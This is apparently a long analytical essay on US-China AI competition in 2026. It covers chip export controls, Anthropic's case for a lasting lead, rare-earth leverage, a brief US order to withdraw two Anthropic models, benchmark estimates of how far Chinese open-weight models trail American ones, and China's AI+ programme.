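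American policy in 2026 did not follow a single plan. The H200s in Hong Kong had about 800 times the computing power that a data centre in Johor may now rent to a Chinese company without a licence. In January, Kessler had defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is the market-share version of the argument. The November rule came from officials who cared more about keeping computing power scarce. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau's announcement.

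### Anthropic's case for a long lead

Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the fullest case for using the controls to secure a lead. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models by 2028, and that this lead would let democracies set the rules for AI.

The reasoning is that a company with more chips can train larger models, serve more customers and run more experiments. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. As in the threshold version, the gap is supposed to widen as AI takes over the research. Chinese developers can hire excellent people and get cheap electricity, but these don't make up for a lack of chips.

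The paper cites an estimate that the total processing performance of Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could still produce more in 2027 than in 2026, because its percentage would also halve if its output rose from 4 units of computing power to 6 while Nvidia's rose from 100 to 300. The figures compare two companies rather than two countries, so they leave out other Chinese chipmakers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the foreign chips that Chinese companies own or rent. Another estimate in the paper gives America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens the controls.

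Anthropic describes competition on four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who makes the best use of them in the economy and government
- global distribution, or whose AI stack the rest of the world runs on
- resilience, or who keeps politics stable while AI changes the economy.

The company thinks intelligence matters most because better models also win customers, but it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply. Like Sriram Krishnan of the White House, it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, yet it expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center" soon. Its position therefore lies between the threshold and market-share versions of the argument.

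The paper then describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in the controls, and American models are one to two years ahead and extending their lead. When an American company releases a model with a major new ability, China doesn't have an equivalent until 2029 or 2030. More countries join the American side because it has the best technology, which enlarges both the market and the coalition that writes AI's rules. Washington can also press Beijing to cooperate on safety. In the second scenario, the gaps stay open, Chinese models are only months behind, and China puts them to work faster. Its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries.

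To achieve the better outcome, Anthropic wants more money for enforcement and tighter limits on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It also asks for support for American AI exports and measures against copying American models.

Anthropic would gain from nearly all of this. Chinese developers compete with it on price and take customers from it by copying. Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them, so restricting chip sales to China costs it nothing and may leave more for it to buy. Some of Anthropic's evidence, however, comes from people with other interests, such as the Chinese executives who say the shortage of compute is a chief constraint on their work.

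The argument is weakest in explaining how a lead would let democracies set the rules. The paper says that a long lead would give them "breathing room" to set norms, and that the best technology would attract partners. It does not explain why India, for instance, would adopt American views on AI because American models were 18 months ahead. Democracies would also have to use the time to agree on rules, since a lead held by private companies does not create any, and the paper says little about what those rules would be. It argues more convincingly that companies with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also called for slowing AI development down.

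### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, equal to a third of what Huawei earned from AI chips in 2025. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents, such as procurement notices and building contracts, and found projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (2026). The project total includes buildings and power supplies, so the chips themselves cost less.

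Supporters of the controls can answer that the controls only need to keep China's total well below America's, not stop every chip. They can add that smuggled chips are expensive, come without the maker's support and are hard to gather in the numbers that a frontier model requires. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reported that, by Nvidia's accounts, customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, or about 8% of its revenue. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was therefore nearly $100 billion, and even the Supermicro case is small by comparison.

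Renting mattered more because it was done openly, appeared to be legal and supplied chips in large quantities. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule should make this much harder. A company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would be enough to answer customers' questions but of little use for training one very large model. However, if the rule pushes a Chinese company from renting American chips in Malaysia to using Huawei's, Washington can no longer threaten to cut it off.

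Chip controls cannot directly stop distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy the stronger model's abilities. American companies do not sell access to their best models in China, but Anthropic says that Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get access. It quotes an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend. This is good evidence that distillation is common, but it does not show how much of China's progress distillation explains.

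Distillation also takes compute, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to limit it indirectly. A developer that only copies another company's models will stay behind that company. The surest protection against distillation is to let fewer people use the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Restricting access, however, conflicts with the aim of getting the whole world to use American AI.

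Anthropic itself estimates that American models were "at least several months" ahead in May 2026, after more than three and a half years of controls. It attributes the short lead to the loopholes, but that could explain away almost any result, since every system of controls has loopholes. The November rule offers a fairer test. If rented chips were a main reason Chinese companies kept up, those companies should fall further behind during 2027 and 2028.

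### Does selling keep China dependent?

Huang, whose company had billions of dollars at stake, argued that keeping Nvidia out of China helps its Chinese competitors. By his account, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to learn Huawei's software, and the money they would have spent on them pays for Huawei's research. If American companies kept selling, the lock-in that the Action Plan counts on would apply to Chinese engineers too, and Washington could still threaten to cut them off.

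Anthropic replies that China set out to make its own chips long before the October 2022 controls, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip fund, and would have continued whether or not it could buy from Nvidia. The paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. If so, selling chips to China gives it more compute without giving America more leverage. The sales could even hurt American exports elsewhere, because Huawei would have more chips to sell abroad if Nvidia met part of Chinese demand.

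Beijing's conduct suggests that Huang was partly right. In 2025 China's internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in 2026 the government held up the H200s while its own companies were short of compute. It probably did so because it thought imports threatened Chinese chipmakers, though it may also have feared hidden defects or wanted leverage in negotiations. But the same conduct defeats his policy, because Beijing can forbid Chinese companies to buy the chips.

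James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market. But chips are so scarce there that most of the market may still amount to very little compute, and Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. The controls seem to have given Chinese chipmakers loyal customers, as Huang warned, but the chipmakers do not yet have the equipment to supply them properly.

### China's own chokepoint

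China holds a similar position in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

Beijing has used this position to respond to American measures. In December 2024, in what many saw as retaliation for new chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in semiconductors and weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes what followed. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more and claimed authority over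 goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Like the American foreign direct product rule, which it copied, this last measure would have required foreign manufacturers to get another country's permission to sell their own products.

Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in South Korea at the end of that month. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of companies on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China therefore got relief from American controls with a product that requires no lead in AI or in any very new technology.

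Export controls have also put pressure on countries outside the US-China dispute, as when China set terms for how European manufacturers could use chips made in Europe. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked the re-export of chips that Nexperia makes in Europe and sends to China for finishing, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to halt production. Within weeks a Chinese ministry let shipments resume on condition that the chips were for "civilian use", Space Daily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025) reported.

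After the remote-access rule of November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. The pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls ends on 10 January. Because the extensions are short, American officials have to consider the risk that China will restore these restrictions whenever they think of tightening the chip controls. The April 2025 licensing requirements for dysprosium, terbium and five other rare earths remain in force.

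Chips give the United States the same kind of power that rare earths give China. Each country can refuse to supply something that others cannot soon replace, or attach conditions when it does supply it. The rules imposed this way are suppliers' terms and national laws that apply abroad. Neither country has used this power to get others to adopt a technical standard or sign a treaty on AI. Each refusal also weakens the power by giving customers a reason to pay for a substitute. Rare earth refining plants are probably easier to copy than ASML's chipmaking machines, so the US advantage may last longer.

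### The withdrawal of two American models

On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls on an American company's AI models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public a few days earlier, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for selected users. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

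The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. In the same weeks OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

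Foreign customers had done nothing to provoke the order and had no say in ending it. The European Commission said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Several European researchers called the episode a wake-up call in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) concludes that Europe's power to regulate AI gives it no control over whether it can use the best models.

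European companies may not act on the warning. Most still care more about performance than independence, according to the sociologist Francesca Musiani in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The article's examples of companies choosing American suppliers, such as the French defence group Thales's agreement with Google Cloud, date from May, before the order, so they do not show how customers reacted to it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) noted critics' complaints that the order gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. The order also gave those developers a selling point, since Washington cannot switch off a downloaded model.

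## Chinese models and the size of the US lead

The Chinese open-weight developers who stood to gain from the June 2026 order first alarmed Washington in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. How far they trail the best American models matters for step 2 of the argument, that the leader keeps its lead long enough to use it. Measurements published in 2026 put the gap at between about two and eight months, and much of the spread comes from differences in what was compared.

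### DeepSeek R1

R1 is an open-weight reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. DeepSeek's chatbot was the first consumer chatbot to show the model's full reasoning. The DeepSeek app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and a few days later Nvidia's share price fell almost 20%.

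Much of the shock came from the price. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so people were wrong to compare it with an American company's whole budget. Still, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training R1 took only about a fifth as much computing as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

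American officials had relied on export controls and their companies' much larger budgets to keep China well behind, but after R1 neither seemed enough. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Others called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup’s low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) quotes the tech writer Azeem Azhar, who wrote of shattered "Western assumptions of technological primacy". Unlike the Soviet Union, which launched its satellite before America had one, DeepSeek reproduced something that OpenAI had already shown.

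Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's lag at 130 days. He counts from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For R1, the count starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.7, higher than the preview's 135.8 but lower than the 142.7 of the full o1, which had come out five weeks before R1.

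R1 came about as close to closed models as any open model has. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, averaged the results of leading benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that closed models led open ones by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing once R1 was out, and by 3.3 points in mid-2026. The trend from 2024 into early 2025 suggested that Chinese models would take the lead within months, but they did not.

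### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2025 Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K2, which Azhar likened to Yuri Gagarin's flight because it proved that R1 had not been a fluke. Still, every model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one scale, was American. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

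DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. By the company's own tests, it was about level with American models that were two months old. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It assigned each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

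p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its final scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and the best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

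CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it has some interest in showing that China is behind. But it chose its tests in advance, and Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same result. V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5 on that index, and GPT-5 had come out eight and a half months earlier.

V4 Pro did much better on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave it 52 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, against 60 for GPT-5.5. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb used the same index to calculate a lag of only 2.2 months, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached V4 Pro's level in February.

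Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model whose coding score worried David Sacks, followed on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot accepted that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

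*Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a Chinese blog post translated by ChinaTalk, placed K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max a full generation behind Fable 5 but said Chinese developers were now following faster. The White House took K3 more seriously. Within a week it accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions or a ban on using their models in America, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Hundreds of companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models, and the government did not impose a ban.

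Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights on 4 November. By Raschka's method, it was then 64 days behind, the smallest lag of any model he lists. The Chinese site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which rates models by how well they handle real users' long tasks.

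### The estimates side by side

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in July that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, tested a newer model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best-known figure is a percentage from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, described in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

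| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Basis | US or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in Business Today | March | Best US and best Chinese model | Difference in score | 2.7% |
| CAISI | 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 16 benchmarks, some private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open and closed models, average since January | ECI | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June | DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
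| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Open and closed models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Epoch's hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Trump has claimed a US lead of a year to a year and a half. Every lead in the table is shorter, and of Epoch AI's figures for earlier years, only the maximum of 14 months falls within that range.

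Percentages like Stanford's are the least informative of these figures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and at a "record-low" 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported another record low of around 3%. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%, lower than both of these records, which suggests that the percentages are not on the same scale.

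The percentage gap between two scores also depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, K3 scored 157.3 and Fable 5 scored 162.5, so K3 was 3.2% lower. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had set zero 100 points higher, the same results would be 57.3 and 62.5, and K3 would be 8.3% lower.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough proxy for comparing China with America. In August 2024 Mozilla's average gap fell to half a percentage point, probably because of Llama 3.1 from Meta, an American company. Today the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December by Raschka's count, so China leads America by about three months in open-weight models. Open-weight comparisons also miss the models that Chinese companies keep closed,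 such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The ranking can reverse depending on the skill tested. The Chinese model K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4. A two-month lag on a general index and a six-month lag in hacking can therefore both be accurate. An index's result also depends on how its makers weight each skill. CAISI weighted five domains equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did especially badly, accounted for 40% of the result.

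Developers can tune a model to famous benchmarks, and the questions may end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, tried to gauge the effect by separating private tests from public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests but only four to six on the public ones. CAISI's results have the same pattern. V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100% on a public mathematics contest. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

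The public tests are also easier, so tuning is probably not the whole explanation. Once every strong model gets nearly full marks, a test can't measure the gaps between them. Scores also depend on how much computing the developer lets the model use. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on all its benchmarks, typically with far more tokens than Fable or Sol would need.

Distillation can make the gap between models smaller than the gap between the companies' own research abilities. Observers disagree about how much it helped K3. Mowshowitz thinks copying from Claude clearly helped but was nowhere near the whole explanation. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks its contribution was relatively small at most. If Lambert is right, better defences against copying will do little to lengthen the American lead.

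None of the figures includes models that the public cannot use, such as Claude Mythos Preview, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier in private. The gap between the laboratories could therefore be longer than the public one, or shorter if Chinese companies hold back more than American ones do. Even for released models, the lag depends on the date used to measure it. K3.1 Pro was 53 days behind when Moonshot launched it and 64 days behind when its weights came out 11 days later. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

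### From points to months

On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI found that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This gives a simple conversion:

gap in months = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12

A gap of 5 points is therefore about 4.3 months. When K3 came out, it was 5.2 points, or 4.4 months, behind Fable 5. Comparing release dates gives the same answer in this case, since the first American model to score at least as high as K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, 4.4 months before K3.

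The two methods often disagree. Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points by one method and four months by the other, but at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. American companies were improving faster than that rate in the spring. The record also moves in jumps, because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

Two Chinese models from the same week in April show how much the jumps matter. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, a difference about as large as the margin of error on either score. V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, from August 2025, so it was eight and a half months behind. K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5 and its Pro version. The first American model to beat K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, from November, so K2.6 was only five months behind. A difference of less than two points in score therefore changed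 the estimated lag by three and a half months. In almost any month, people can find a model that supports their claim that China is catching up or falling behind.

Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months is based on a different measure. METR, a research nonprofit, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. In 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so when open models can handle seven-hour tasks, closed models can handle tasks of about twelve hours.

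Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that, by the same estimate, open models double every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. The projection also assumes that closed models will not speed up, though they have before.

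That possibility matters because a constant gap in months can hide a growing gap in ability. Consider a developer that always stays four months behind the leader:

| Rise in the best score | Gap after four months |
|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 2.3 points |
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points |
| 27 points a year | 9 points |

Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the past two years as in the two before, which is roughly the change from the first row to the second. The last row may describe late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was 11.5 points above Fable 5's score five months earlier, a pace of about 27 points a year. Five months is too short to establish a trend, but if the pace continued, a Chinese company four months behind would trail by about as much as GPT-5 trailed GPT-5.5.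 Mowshowitz makes the same point by calling the months "denser now".

### Downloads and use

Chinese companies have done better at getting people to use their models than at making the best ones. By late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of models in the world, according to an analysis of Hugging Face cited by Understanding AI. Hugging Face is the main site where developers publish open-weight models.

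On the platform OpenRouter, models from the leading American and Chinese companies were used about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, giving the Chinese companies about 64% of the combined total. In August, seven of the ten most used models on the platform were Chinese.

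These shares count tokens, and revenue is distributed very differently. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Prices in July 2026 suggest that the imbalance has lasted. In Artificial Analysis's tests, an average job cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with K3 and $2.75 with Fable. If DeepSeek did 64 of 100 such jobs and Fable did the other 36, customers would pay $2.56 for DeepSeek's work and $99 for Fable's. DeepSeek might not even receive the $2.56, since any cloud company can run an open-weight model and charge less than its developer.

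Token counts are also higher for models that write a great deal to reach an answer, as K3 does. Business Standard reports that open models lead in tokens but not in the number of requests. It also reports that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed models, while 57% use open ones. Some companies avoid Chinese models to protect their brand or comply with regulations. Others cannot run the largest ones. K3's files, for example, take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips.

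For many purposes a model a few months old is good enough, so customers can prefer Chinese models without thinking they are the best. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarises, thinks open-weight models became good enough for many purposes between April and July 2026. This weakens the market-share version of the argument, because American companies can keep the best model and still lose most of the everyday work, along with the habits that are supposed to turn sales into standards.

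### How durable the lead is

American companies lead in models. The main contrary source is Stanford's report, which describes a lead that has changed hands several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, America never lost the lead, and CAISI's private tests, which are harder to tune models for, show a wider gap than public tests do. The best Chinese models released in the second half of 2026 were probably three to six months behind the best public American models in general ability and six or seven months behind in hacking.

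The lead has also lasted through the releases of R1, K2 and K3, each of which led people to predict its end. But no company keeps a particular level of ability to itself for long. In early November, anyone with enough chips could download and run a Moonshot model that matched the score Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached at the beginning of September. Lambert writes in Interconnects that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

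Which of these facts matters more depends on the customer. A bank that needs software for ordinary correspondence can wait two months for a free substitute, so an American supplier cannot impose much on it. A defence ministry that wants the strongest available tool for finding flaws in its networks may have to keep accepting American conditions, because by the time a Chinese equivalent arrives, there is a better American tool. A short lead that keeps being renewed can therefore help suppliers set terms for buyers who need the newest model. It helps much less with rules meant to outlast the product, such as treaties.

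The threshold version of the argument depends on the gap widening, and the evidence is mixed. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported, based on CAISI's results, that Chinese models were losing ground. Two months later, AISI found that they were gaining ground in hacking. By late 2026, Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September, the best open model had been three points behind the leader, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so an unknown part of the increase in the gap comes from the new tests.

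The same article reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with American defences against distillation. It suggests that the gap could reach nine months, but K3.1 Pro's short lag at release is evidence against that forecast.

Even a nine-month lead would be shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 and the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought would be decisive. He allowed that months might be enough if AI began to improve very fast, so step 2 depends more on a forecast about AI than on the present gap. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how big it would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

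## China's AI+ programme and where the US trails

The US lead, counted in months, is in the best models, but the Chinese government has built its AI policy around getting AI used. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+, is the main statement of that policy and describes how AI should spread through the economy and government by 2035. If power comes from using a technology widely, China could gain on the United States without having the best model. Step 1 of the argument, that AI gives great power, would still be true, but that power would not necessarily go to the country with the best models.

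### Aims and methods of AI+

The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It has three target dates:

- By 2027, AI should be deeply integrated into all six fields, and the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90%, and AI should be a major source of economic growth.
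- By 2035, China should have fully become an "intelligent" economy and society.

The State Council doesn't define the penetration rate, which could be a share of people, companies or devices. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, robots and household appliances. China could therefore hit the 70% target and gain little, because a factory clerk who buys a new phone with AI features might count towards the target even if the factory works as before.

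China's government wants to make it cheaper and less risky for organisations to try AI. It plans national test sites where companies can try out applications, and rules that allow for failed trials. It also promises public funding, government purchases and cheap access to computing power. It supports open-source models, which companies can adapt without paying a developer, and encourages universities to give students course credit for working on them. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others. The education ministry's plan followed in April 2026.

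Much of the pressure on companies comes through prices. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to give Chinese products a 20% discount when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 110 million yuan would then count as 88 million and beat a foreign bid of 100 million. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips also reportedly get up to half off their electricity. These measures promote self-reliance as well as the spread of AI, and the two aims can conflict, because a hospital that buys slower Chinese chips to get a subsidy may end up using less AI.

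Wasted computing power is another obstacle. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the same collection that local governments rushed to build data centres, often without checking whether anyone needed them. Beijing now wants a national network that sends work to underused centres. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, doubts that embracing AI so wholeheartedly guarantees success.

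### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

The AI+ document never mentions AGI, but the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, mentions it briefly. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*, ends a sentence on agents, robots and other technologies with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original, quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has "explore" without "actively". The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain research projects.

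According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the plan is the first major national policy document in China to mention AGI explicitly. Trivium suggests that Beijing chose a cautious verb because it isn't convinced that ever larger models are the only way to reach AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's collection that the government's 2026 work report leaves AGI out, which suggests that officials see it as a longer-term goal. The forum post instead takes the brevity of the plan's reference to AGI as a sign that the planners don't understand how important AGI would be.

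The plan is not cautious about AI in general. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out that it mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", but Chorzempa finds military metaphors and talk of fierce international competition in it, and thinks it is strikingly similar to the American Action Plan. The plan also orders feasibility studies for extremely large computing clusters. China would need such clusters for a serious attempt at AGI, but it would also need them if it wanted hundreds of millions of people to use ordinary AI.

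### Where the United States trails

Americans who fear losing the lead often point to measures other than model quality. Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, and appear in its *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) and, for the United States, in Li (2026), *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*. The figures for cloud computing and robotaxis are from DigiChina.

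| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
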